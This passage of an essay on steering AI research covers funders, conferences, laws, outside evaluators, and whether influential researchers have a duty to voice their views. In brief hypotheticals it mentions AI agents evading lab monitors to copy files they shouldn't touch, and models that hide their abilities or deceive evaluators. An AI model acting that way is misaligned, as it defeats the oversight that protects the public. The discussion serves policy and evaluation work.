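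Some people changed their topic. One humanities scholar said that, with a free choice, they would "look more like a traditional humanities scholar". Others kept their topic but relabelled it. Another interviewee described humanities researchers rebranding themselves as AI ethics specialists while funders were pulling out of the humanities. A computer scientist warned that people might suddenly decide their last ten years of work had been AI.

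A funder needs to know whether it is paying for new research or for existing work with a new label. Suppose a call for research on deception by AI models attracts 80 proposals, where a similar call once attracted 20. If 45 of the extra 60 come from people who were already studying fraud or persuasion and have added a paragraph about AI, the call has produced 15 new projects, but anyone who counts titles will think it produced 60. The funder could get a better estimate by comparing each proposed experiment with the applicant's earlier papers.

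Berman and colleagues can't say how common either response is, because they recruited people partly through other participants and chose networks that had already adopted the AI label, where adaptation to funders is probably most common. In their interviews, people who had adapted to funders explain how it happens.

### What a conference can require

Researchers need conference papers to get jobs and promotions, so organisers can attach conditions to accepting papers. NeurIPS did so in 2020, when it required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible good and bad consequences for society. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply to their work could say so. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist question about negative effects.

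*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) draws on several studies of how authors responded to such requirements. Many opted out or wrote very little, and those who wrote more tended to stress benefits and avoid discussing risks. Some didn't know what to write, because a new theorem may have no foreseeable use and few computer scientists have any training in ethics. Others may have been writing with their reviewers in mind.

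This is unsurprising given the incentives. An author who writes that her method could help governments track dissidents gives a reviewer a reason to object and gets nothing for her honesty. She can meet the requirement in one sentence by writing that better image recognition may benefit medicine. She also writes her answer after finishing the research, when even a sincere one comes too late to change the design.

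Funders can ask researchers about a project's risks earlier than conferences can. The Ethics and Society Review, which began at Stanford, makes grant money conditional on researchers engaging with those risks while they can still choose a different dataset or drop an experiment. This timing is an argument for such conditions, though grant applicants have as much reason as conference authors to write what the reader wants.

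Attention to social questions has shifted within the field for other reasons too. Markus and colleagues used a classifier to analyse about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams of only computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of sentences on social concerns in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 26% to 4%, although these teams were far more likely to focus a paper on a social question (35% of their papers, against 8%). Markus and colleagues offer changing norms in computer science as one explanation. But their classifier also counts applications such as healthcare and hate speech detection as social concerns, so an author could score highly without considering what harm her own work might do.

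### The proposal that NeurIPS seek consensus on policy

A conference could also use its reputation to speak to governments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that science contributes to policy by producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus among experts. In Bommasani's view, AI researchers produce plenty of evidence, with more than 25,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. The International Scientific Report on AI, by Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts, synthesises it well, but nobody had an established process for finding out what the field agrees on.

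Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could do this better than the alternatives because outsiders respect it and it draws scientists from every branch of AI, more than 16,000 of them in person in 2024. Government summits on AI are too political for the job. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about the full range of AI's risks, and at the 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity.

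The proposal borrows its procedure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and for balance across regions, disciplines and genders. The authors meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement by discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use fixed terms tied to probabilities, so "likely" means the same thing throughout. In these cases they can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

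These rules partly answer Barbara Grosz's objection to societies that speak for members who disagree, because readers would see who dissented. They work best on questions of fact. A panel could estimate how likely current tests are to catch a model that hides its abilities. Whether a government should spend £100 million on better tests depends on what else it could fund, such as hospitals or schools, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those.

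Industry's role at NeurIPS is a harder problem. Companies employ many attendees, supply some of the conference's leaders and pay a large part of its costs. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing. But a conflict in reviewing usually involves one reviewer and one paper, so the organisers can find another reviewer. A statement on how governments should regulate frontier labs would affect the employers of a large share of its drafters. If NeurIPS excluded them from the drafting, it would lose the people who know the most capable models best.

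The IPCC also has an advantage over NeurIPS because governments created it and help set the scope of its reports, which gives them some stake in the answers. After Bommasani wrote the proposal, the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, inspired by the IPCC. Bommasani argued that rival bodies can make consensus harder to reach. If so, a NeurIPS process might do best to supply that panel with material.

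### Laws that reach research

Governments can set rules that bind the labs, and some of these apply before a model is ready to sell. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

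The framework has to cover models that a company uses only internally. If a lab trains a model, never releases it, and uses it to design experiments for the next one, the California Act still requires the lab to address the danger that the model might evade human oversight. The lab must also regularly send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A law that covered only products would not impose these duties. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

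The European Union's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. But a company that trains a general-purpose model for sale in Europe has to consider the law during training. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer also has to document how it trained the model and test it for dangerous behaviour, which is much easier if its researchers keep the right records as they go.

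Both laws leave ordinary university research almost untouched, because few academics will ever come near these thresholds. Four Nvidia H100 chips, at a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, would need about 2,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Neither law lets officials veto a training run or sets how a lab divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, far less than labs have paid to recruit a single researcher, so the Act's effect will depend more on what disclosure reveals than on the fines.

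Legal duties may still change behaviour more than published principles do. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues) reviews a 2020 study of 21 AI practitioners in Australia, who were more concerned with whether their systems complied with the law than with wider ethical effects. A legislature can make use of this concern by writing a safeguard into law, but people who look mainly to the law may pay little attention to a risk that legislators have missed.

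Lawmakers learn about such risks partly from witnesses, who increasingly come from companies. Industry supplied 37% of witnesses on AI in 2025, nearly three times its share in 2017, while academia's share fell to 15%, according to Stanford HAI. Company researchers know the newest systems best, but they are describing their employers' products to people who might regulate those products.

### Persuading those who decide

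Outsiders who hold none of these powers have to persuade someone who does. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) reports how twelve decision-makers in North America and Europe use influence and who influences them. The respondents came from universities, government, business and civil society, and each received a questionnaire adapted to their job and designed to take about 15 minutes. It combined rating scales, such as how many people a new idea of theirs would reach, with open questions, such as what event had changed their work. The paper gives each respondent an invented name but uses their real answers and quotations.

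Their list of thirteen levers goes beyond allocation, vetoes, admission, rules and persuasion. It includes regulators and governance, but also norms, labels, personal contacts and events where a field's members meet. One respondent, a political scientist, recalled a small doctoral workshop where everyone had to read and comment on everyone else's papers beforehand. A senator said he tests lobbyists by asking who disagrees with them and why, and he discounts their view if he later discovers a major objection they left out. A researcher who wants him to fund safety work should therefore tell him the best case against it.

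Most respondents felt able to change their organisations. Many also said that outsiders could reach them, which Mackenzie and colleagues found hard to reconcile with how closed those organisations are to the public. One civil servant claimed to be accessible but refused to answer most questions and asked not to be identifiable.

The study ends with five hypotheses: that informal methods of influence are gaining on formal ones; that business marketing and public disengagement dominate institutions; that big technology companies work strategically on both formal and informal power; that informal influence remains confined to separate elites; and that collective action is growing fast through large initiatives. The questionnaires can suggest these hypotheses but can't test them. Answers from a single point in time don't show whether collective action is growing, and people inside an institution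 may be slow to notice that marketing dominates it.

Twelve people is also a very small sample. If six of twelve randomly chosen decision-makers agreed with a statement, the true share among all decision-makers could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. Even if all twelve agreed, the true share could be as low as 78%. Mackenzie and colleagues didn't choose people at random, and their respondents ranged from an AI institute's scientific director to a rabbi, so the real uncertainty is greater than these ranges. They say that their findings may not generalise and that they were not looking for statistical patterns. The senator's test of lobbyists is still worth knowing about as one man's practice.

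### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators depend heavily on persuasion, because a lab must agree before they can examine its internal work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to understand what happens inside models.

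The companies' leaders and the evaluators both had to agree to the arrangement, and nobody else could have forced it. California's Act requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to give any assessor access to their systems. Academics could supply some of the expertise, and a conference could provide a place to present the results, but neither can make a lab grant access. A lab that grants access can also limit it. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and Anthropic gives METR more access than it gives its other evaluators.

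Who pays for an evaluation affects whether outsiders will trust the findings. METR has relied mainly on donations and has declined payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to models and computing credits. That makes philanthropists important to evaluation, even though they have no say over whether a lab allows it. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a company with investors, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which bought a stake in 2025. This need not bias Goodfire's work, but readers of its reports should know about it.

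Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The effect of a redaction depends on what it removes. Suppose an assessor stages 200 attempts by AI agents to copy files they shouldn't touch, and the lab's monitors miss 30. The lab has a good reason to remove the instructions for evading the monitors. If it also removed the number 30, readers would learn only that a test had taken place. An assessor could guard against this by insisting on the right to say where the company made cuts and whether she objected.

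Delays and redactions would affect an academic assessor more than a full-time evaluator. A doctoral student with two years of funding left can't easily wait nine months for permission to publish, and she might choose a safer topic. Her funder could help by funding only work that comes with a firm right to publish. Conferences could require authors to disclose any redactions a company had made, as they already do for funding sources.

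Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. In the United States, those examiners work for government agencies, and banks must admit them. The agency that supervises national banks is funded largely by fees the banks must pay, so a bank can't withhold money from an examiner it dislikes. A government that wanted the same for AI could require access and charge the labs for it. It would have to decide separately which findings to make public, because bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, while METR can publish its own.

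## The argument that influence brings a duty to speak

Some of the people who can change AI research practice have views on what the field should do and keep them private. The argument that such a person ought to speak has five premises:

1. She can affect research practice, or people take her as an authority on it.
2. She holds a considered view that others lack.
3. Her silence misleads people or makes a worse outcome likelier.
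4. Speaking costs less than it is worth.
5. Her view is reliable enough to be useful.

Therefore, she ought to state it.

The "ought" is a duty to speak that other obligations, such as a promise of confidentiality, may outweigh. Later sections fully test premises 3, 4 and 5, which depend on evidence about what researchers believe, what happens to those who speak and how reliable their opinions are. Premises 1 and 2 identify the people who might have the duty.

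### Who has influence, and what they know

Philosophical work on dissent supports premise 1. In *The Duty to Object*, Lackey (2018) argues that people have a duty to object to false, unwarranted or harmful statements, and that the duty grows with their status. If a colleague makes a sexist remark, a tenured white male professor has a greater duty to object than a junior black woman, because listeners are more likely to believe him and he risks less. Lackey cites Kevin Munger's Twitter experiment, in which automated accounts rebuked users who posted racist abuse. Users posted significantly fewer slurs after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. Rebuking abuse is very different from giving advice on research, but AI researchers probably also listen more to someone well known.

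Lackey is writing about objections to what somebody has already said, so her account fits best when, for example, a lab's executives announce that its safety work is adequate and a senior researcher there disagrees. The five-premise argument goes further, because it implies that people should volunteer opinions on questions nobody has raised.

A critic of premise 1 might reply that people with power should use it rather than talk. The critic is right about the resources a person controls. If a research director thinks her lab neglects deception by models, she can assign ten engineers to the problem, which would do more than a speech. But she can't reassign engineers at a rival company or rewrite a funder's criteria, so she can only try to persuade the people who can.

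The premise also covers people whom the public treats as authorities, whether or not they know the subject. A physicist famous for work on black holes may have thought little about AI. If an interviewer asks him how AI labs should divide their budgets, his fame is a reason to admit that he doesn't know. It gives him a duty to offer an opinion only if premise 5 also holds.

A small contribution can be worth making even in a large field, where members may doubt that they have any influence. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, discusses this doubt as the problem of insignificant hands. When only many people together can produce a result, each may decide that her own contribution is pointless, and then nobody contributes. But suppose a government will act on a letter once enough researchers sign, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely to be enough. Each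 signature then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that makes the government act, so signing is worthwhile if the benefit of that action is more than a thousand times the burden of signing. A policy that affects millions of people could easily meet that condition. If the government has already decided to ignore the letter, however, the chance is zero. The philosopher Frank Hindriks, whom Politi cites, accordingly requires people to contribute only when the prospect of success is good enough.

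Premise 2 requires a considered view, and many influential people have none. A professor may have spent twenty years on computer vision without asking whether the field should spend more or less on it. The argument might then seem to let people avoid the duty by not thinking about the question. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, offers a reply based on a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person who creates an unreasonable risk is reckless if she knows she is doing so, and negligent if she doesn't know but should. A landowner who burns off dry brush without thinking about how to control the fire is to blame for the damage next door. A research director who never considers the foreseeable effects of her own work is negligent in the same way, so her lack of an opinion doesn't excuse her. But she has a weaker obligation to form opinions about parts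 of the field she has nothing to do with.

The phrase "that others lack" can mean two things. Others may lack the view itself, for example because a lab researcher changed her mind after seeing unpublished test results. Or they may know the view but not know that she holds it. Anyone who follows the news has heard that AI might escape human control, but a legislator still learns something if a researcher who leads a team training the most capable models says she agrees.

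Lackey thinks a person's duty to object can shrink or disappear when other people object. If someone at a party gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant, one correction is enough. Beliefs that resist evidence need more than one objection, and she thinks everyone present should almost certainly object to a racist belief. By this reasoning, a researcher has no duty to repeat a point that everybody accepts, but might have a duty to repeat a disputed one even after dozens of others have made it.

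### Four grounds for the duty

Someone could accept all five premises and still say that speaking is admirable but not obligatory. There are four main reasons to think it is obligatory, and each applies to different people.

| Ground | Who has the duty | What weakens it | What could satisfy it besides speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences | Anyone whose statement would do enough good | Others have already spoken | Anything that does more good |
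| Honesty | Anyone who misleads others about her view | The audience knows she can't speak freely | Telling people that she is holding something back |
| Complicity | Anyone whose work contributes to the harm | She contributes very little | Changing the work or leaving it |
| Role of scientist | Researchers in the field | An institution takes over the task | Helping colleagues to speak for the group |

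Suppose a safety researcher resigns because she thinks her lab's work is too dangerous, but tells everyone that she wants more time with her family. She no longer contributes to the work, so complicity gives her little further duty, but she has been dishonest with her colleagues. Whether giving her real reasons would have done any good depends on whether anyone would have acted on them. If she is still a scientist, she may also owe the field an account of the danger she saw firsthand.

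The appeal to consequences is the most flexible of the four, because it can also count against speaking. If a researcher could spend an afternoon either fixing a fault in her lab's monitoring system or writing an essay that twelve people will read, she should fix the fault. Premises 3 and 4 rest mostly on this appeal, but premise 3 also mentions misleading people. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake may think it wrong to mislead people even when the truth would change nothing.

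In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe applied a strict standard of honesty to people in AI safety. They had met many who privately thought that all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) should stop, but who publicly supported milder policies to keep their influence. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain, even when it involved no outright falsehoods.

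One reader replied that most people would call the conduct misleading rather than lying, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't hide that she would prefer $20. The reader was right about this, and a researcher may likewise promote whatever policy she thinks achievable, as long as she doesn't let people believe it is her first choice.

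A researcher can therefore stay silent about many things and still be honest. If she has never discussed her lab's budget, she has probably deceived nobody about it. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, also criticises the standard account of what listeners may infer from silence, because it leaves out people with little power, many of whom would risk too much by objecting.

Complicity depends on what a person contributes to the harm. Douglas writes, in Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?*, that scientists who recognise plausible harmful effects of their work and do nothing about them are reckless. Speaking out is only one thing they could do, and it may not be enough. A chemist who publicly condemns the poison she makes still contributes to the harm by making it. Speaking out reduces a person's complicity mainly when their silence contributed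 to the harm, as it may for a safety researcher whose presence reassures the public about work she thinks is too dangerous.

### What scientists owe as scientists

Some professions release their members from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crime, which anyone else ought to report, because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman claimed that scientists needed a similar freedom, because knowledge was so valuable that nothing should hamper the search for it.

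Douglas rejects this claim for two reasons. First, people don't value knowledge above everything else. If they did, they would let scientists test chemicals on their children. Second, scientists can't hand all of this responsibility to others, because many of the choices that matter happen during the research itself, for example when a researcher adjusts a method or interprets an unclear result. Overseers would need authority over every such choice, so scientists must either accept the responsibility or give up much of their freedom to direct their own research.

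One of Douglas's examples is the first test of a plutonium bomb. Scientists on the project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out beforehand that it could not. Only someone immersed in the project could have done this. But the wartime programme was secret, and Bethe met her standard without telling the public anything. Her argument directly supports a duty to weigh consequences, but it needs a further step to support a duty to speak.

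One argument for that step is that science governs itself. Douglas counts "the burdens of governance in the scientific community" among scientists' responsibilities, and a field can hardly set its priorities well if its members conceal their views about them. Another argument is that scientists who want to choose their own research are asking the public to trust their judgement, which the public can't assess if scientists never explain it.

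Official guidance has moved some way in this direction. According to Michigan State University's *Shaping the Future of Science*, the US National Academy of Sciences guide *On Being a Scientist* dealt narrowly with research integrity in 1989 but by 1995 included a responsibility to communicate findings. That is still much less than a responsibility to tell a field what to work on. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, observes that recent statements also expect scientists to benefit humanity and tie their freedom to that responsibility.

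Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue more narrowly, in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, that machine learning researchers should openly state and defend their claims that a method will benefit society or work well in practice. Researchers often make such claims, which help them win money and influence, but usually support them only with test scores. One paper described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance", and police later arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a face recognition error.

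Critics object that this is outside a machine learning scientist's role, that these researchers lack training in social questions, and that extra demands would restrict free inquiry. Kou and colleagues reply that there is a middle ground between "doing it all" and "doing nothing at all", so researchers needn't become social scientists. They add that outside pressure can improve research. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that used very uniform groups of patients, and scientists came to accept a second approach as valid, one closer to ordinary medical practice.

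Researchers already make claims about priorities whenever they apply for funding, because they argue that their project deserves money that other projects could use. If Kou and colleagues are right, applicants have a duty to defend those claims, which is easier to justify than a general duty to volunteer opinions. But Kou and colleagues go too far when they reject the option of leaving social claims out of papers. They argue that readers will infer the claims anyway. That would make authors responsible for whatever their readers assume, and a mathematician who made no such claims could reasonably refuse to defend them.

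Other critics see a scientist's authority as a reason for restraint. Among the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* (2025), the arguments against campaigning on policy were that it could bias science and that scientists might abuse their position. The arguments in favour were that science needs defending and that scientists have duties as experts and citizens. The worry about abuse applies directly to premise 1, because an audience that trusts a researcher's measurements may also trust her political views without good reason.

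*Taking action on developmental toxicity*, a paper on scientists' duties to protect children from toxic exposure, replies that objectivity means even-handedness rather than neutrality, since no scientist should be neutral about whether the earth is flat. This works for facts, but not for the value judgements in a research priority. A researcher can reduce the risk of abuse by separating her facts from her value judgements. For example, she can state that current tests miss a third of deceptive models, and then explain why she would spend money on better tests.

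### Two posts from 2025

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants more people to state their beliefs about AI's dangers plainly and often. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem. He thinks this is compatible with politeness, since a speaker can tell a senator that they can still work together even if they disagree. Someone who fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but talks only about terrorists making bioweapons would not be showing courage in this sense. A lab employee would be if she said that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that she was trying to build it because she expected to do it better than the next person. Soares calls that statement courageous,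 though he thinks her conduct is perhaps a bit cowardly.

His evidence that bluntness works comes largely from responses to the book. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and some officials praised the book only in private. These responses show that blunt authors can win over some eminent readers, but they are little evidence of what would happen to an employee who was equally blunt about her employer.

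A reader who disagreed with Soares on much else accepted his advice about how to share concerns, but wasn't convinced that people should always share them. Soares doesn't explicitly say that everyone who holds a view has a duty to share it. Much of his argument is about effectiveness, so it supports premise 4 more than any claim about duty.

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, published that September, Bagiński and Buteau addressed a narrower group: people who joined frontier labs to make AI safer, who think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control, and who would prefer a ban on AGI. They argue that these people should publicly oppose the race and support a ban, at least until somebody knows how to build such systems safely. They add that those with influence inside a lab should also press it to let employees speak without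 official retaliation and, if that fails, say so publicly.

Bagiński and Buteau give three reasons for speaking publicly. First, silence stops people from learning how many others share their view. Second, working in a lab tends to change people for the worse, and almost certainly does so if they have never stated their views publicly. Third, when idealists stay silent, outsiders can't tell them apart from people who join labs for other motives, which gives those people an alibi. The first reason applies to any widely held private view. The second is less convincing, because a public commitment could also stop someone from changing her mind when she learns something new.

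Bagiński and Buteau's post combines a general claim, that people should say what they believe, with a specific one, that they should support a ban. A researcher who thinks a ban would be disastrous follows the general claim by saying so. In replies to the post, several people said what they believed. One commenter opposed any ban or pause but wanted employees at OpenAI and other labs to feel free to call for one. Another, who worked on capabilities at OpenAI, opposed a general ban but would support one on dangerous superintelligence. A third, who worked on capabilities at Anthropic, thought that a worldwide halt lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. Only the third view came close to what Bagiński and Buteau wanted.

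The specific claim therefore needs its own defence, which would have to show that a ban is desirable and achievable, and that calling for one would help. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind conceded in the replies that a ban might seem nice in theory, but he thought it politically unrealistic and likely to be badly implemented. He added that he could lose influence inside his lab by calling for one.

Bagiński and Buteau also want their community to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of people who join labs without speaking out. They limit the duty to people who already prefer a ban, but onlookers can't tell whether a silent researcher is hiding support for a ban or opposes one. A reader of Leahy and Gabe's earlier post worried that such a standard would lead people to treat sincere disagreement as dishonesty. It would be fairer to ask lab researchers to state their views and not to penalise unwelcome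 answers.

### Is it too much to ask, or somebody else's job?

A duty to correct every mistaken opinion about AI would leave no time for research. Lackey recognises this problem and treats a person's effective objections as limited, like the money she can give to charity. Colleagues soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything at department meetings. A researcher who wants to influence how her field treats deception by models may therefore do better to write one careful argument than to post about it every day.

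Limiting each person to a fair share of the work would also help. The philosopher Liam Murphy defends such a limit for charity, arguing that morality should not demand more sacrifice from one person because others do less than they should. Lackey rejects the limit using the example of two children drowning in a pond while two adults stand nearby. If one adult saves a child and the other does nothing, the first can't leave the second child to drown just because he has done his share. Likewise, if three of the four people who know that a lab's safety test is broken say nothing, the fourth has more reason to speak.

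This makes the duty more demanding for influential people, especially where few of them are willing to speak. Lackey suggests that a group will usually share the burden, but she admits that this is only the start of an answer. Stating an opinion once doesn't take long. For most researchers, the main burden is the risk to their job or their relationships with colleagues, which premise 4 has to take into account.

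Politi challenges the assumption that the duty falls on individuals. He argues that the responsibilities of science belong primarily to groups, because no scientist can carry all of them, and that a group should divide them among its members. For example, everyone on a beach ought to help a drowning swimmer, but if they all dive in, some of them may need rescuing too, so a lifeguard takes the task. The others should still check that the lifeguard is acting and step in if not.

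This would suit a research team or a professional society. One member could collect colleagues' views, another could present them, and a postdoc with a paper due at the end of the month could keep working on it. Douglas likewise argues in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research* that the minimum standards are more demanding for the scientific community than for an individual scientist. But in a 2021 passage that Politi quotes, she also holds that responsibility must ultimately rest with individuals.

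Nobody is assigned to speak for AI research as a whole. At the 2015 panel on who speaks for AI, researchers couldn't agree on whether professional societies should take positions. If no group has arranged for anybody to speak, a collective duty to speak can't excuse an individual researcher's silence, though it may change what she ought to do. A well-known professor might do more good by persuading a society to survey its members and publish both majority and minority views than by writing an essay herself, since the survey would give less famous members a chance to be heard.

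### When the duty is strict

Philosophers distinguish perfect duties, which require a particular act, from imperfect ones, which leave some choice about how and when to fulfil them. Keeping a promise to visit a friend in hospital on Tuesday is a perfect duty. Giving to charity is usually imperfect, because the giver can choose the cause and the amount. Lackey considers the duty to object imperfect, but thinks it can sometimes require a particular act. For example, a cancer researcher may generally choose where to criticise bad treatments. But if a colleague at a conference plans to use a protocol that the researcher has tried for three years and found useless and often harmful, the researcher must tell the colleague.

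The duty to speak becomes strict when a researcher has the relevant knowledge, there is an identifiable person to tell, and a particular statement could prevent the harm. Opinions on research priorities rarely meet these conditions. A researcher who thinks her field should spend more on monitoring AI agents can say so this year or next, in a talk, a paper or a letter. But if a director is about to cancel the only monitoring project because he believes another team is covering it, and she knows that the other team stopped in March, she should tell him before he decides.

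Special relationships can also make the duty strict. Lackey's example is a university president, who may have to comment publicly on a campus incident even if others know more about it, because speaking for the university is part of the job. A researcher who agrees to testify before a legislature takes on a similar duty to answer its questions candidly.

A person can fulfil the duty without persuading anyone. For Lackey, an objection must aim to correct the record, but the speaker may know in advance that nobody will accept it. For a researcher with a view on priorities, a reasonable minimum is to state it clearly to people who could act on it or who would otherwise misunderstand her position, and to give her main reasons and disclose any financial interest in the result. A memo may be enough if only her managers can act, but it won't correct a false impression she has given the public. Signing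 an open letter is enough only if its text matches what she thinks. An anonymous survey answer adds to a count, but it doesn't carry the authority of her name.

### Four people

A first-year PhD student thinks her field spends too much effort on raising test scores. She has little influence, and dozens of senior people have made the same complaint, so premises 1 and 2 are both weak. Lackey thinks a graduate student who speaks out publicly at great personal sacrifice does more than duty requires. The student should still think about the effects of her own project and answer honestly if her supervisor asks what she thinks of the field. She would have a much stronger duty to report an error she found in a widely used test, but that would be a research result rather than an opinion on priorities.

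The grant officer recommends which proposals her foundation should fund, and she knows which good ideas nobody has proposed. Her opinions affect who gets grants, so applicants have a strong claim to know them. But they may treat anything she says as an instruction. If she announces that work on deception matters most, researchers may relabel their existing projects to match, and she will learn less about what they think is important. She can reduce this risk by publishing her criteria and the reasons for past decisions, and by inviting applicants to argue that her priorities are wrong. She owes applicants these explanations mainly because she spends other people's money, so she would owe them even if she had never been a scientist.

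A vice-president at a frontier lab thinks the lab should give safety research twice its current share of computing power. All four grounds apply to her, and complicity applies more strongly to her than to the student or the grant officer. She should first argue for the change with the chief executive and use whatever budget she controls to support safety research. If she fails, she may have good reasons not to attack the decision in public, including confidentiality and the chance of persuading the company next year. But she can't honestly tell a conference that the company's safety work is sufficient. If the company asks her to, she could decline, or describe the work and say she would do more of it. She can also protect junior staff who speak, as Bagiński and Buteau ask, at far less risk to herself than those staff would face.

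The government adviser briefs a minister on AI every week, so she has plenty of influence. She privately favours slower development but has promised to be politically neutral. Her position resembles that of the defence lawyer, whose silence is acceptable because other people have the job of speaking. Douglas's reasoning suggests checking whether other people fill that role here. If the minister regularly hears from independent researchers who favour a slowdown and from others who oppose one, the adviser can keep her preference to herself. If everyone he meets works for an AI company, she should arrange for him to hear from a wider range of people.

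Neutrality doesn't excuse her from correcting errors. If the minister wrongly believes that a law already lets officials halt a dangerous training run, she must tell him, whichever side that helps. Public campaigning is a different matter. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* warns that people may lose trust in science if scientists mix it with advocacy, but that science may lose just as much credibility if scientists stay silent about threats they judge extreme. An adviser who thinks the danger is extreme can say so in a confidential note, labelled as her opinion, if the rules of her post allow it. If they don't, and she thinks the minister is ignoring the danger, she can resign and speak as a private citizen, though she would lose the weekly meeting.

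## What researchers believe and what their silence conveys

Premise 3 of the argument is that a researcher's silence misleads people or makes a worse outcome more likely. Whether silence misleads people depends on how far the conclusions they draw from it differ from what researchers think. Surveys are the best evidence of what researchers think, although most people invited to take part don't respond.

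### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that is probably the largest of AI researchers so far. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open for a month in the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started it. The team analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, or 4.3% of the number invited. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are mostly about academics.

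These researchers were optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The two groups agreed more about specific harms. From a list, researchers most often picked false information (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%), and the public had the same top three.

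The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%) were all more common. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices have made extinction far more prominent in public debate than it is among researchers' worries.

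That conclusion is broadly right, but the 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted twice. Merging categories also raises the totals for other worries, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

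A majority of respondents also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. When asked how governments should change their AI funding, respondents favoured healthcare and education much more than military uses. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Researchers in industry and academia gave similar answers, with 43% and 47% respectively wanting companies to get explicit permission from creators. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

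Guessing one of a researcher's opinions from another is risky. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. These respondents were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### Why other surveys seem to disagree

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, got results that look very different. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a survey for which the project wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied. Portfolio's Hungarian news report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says that 51% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly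 permanent and severe loss of human power.

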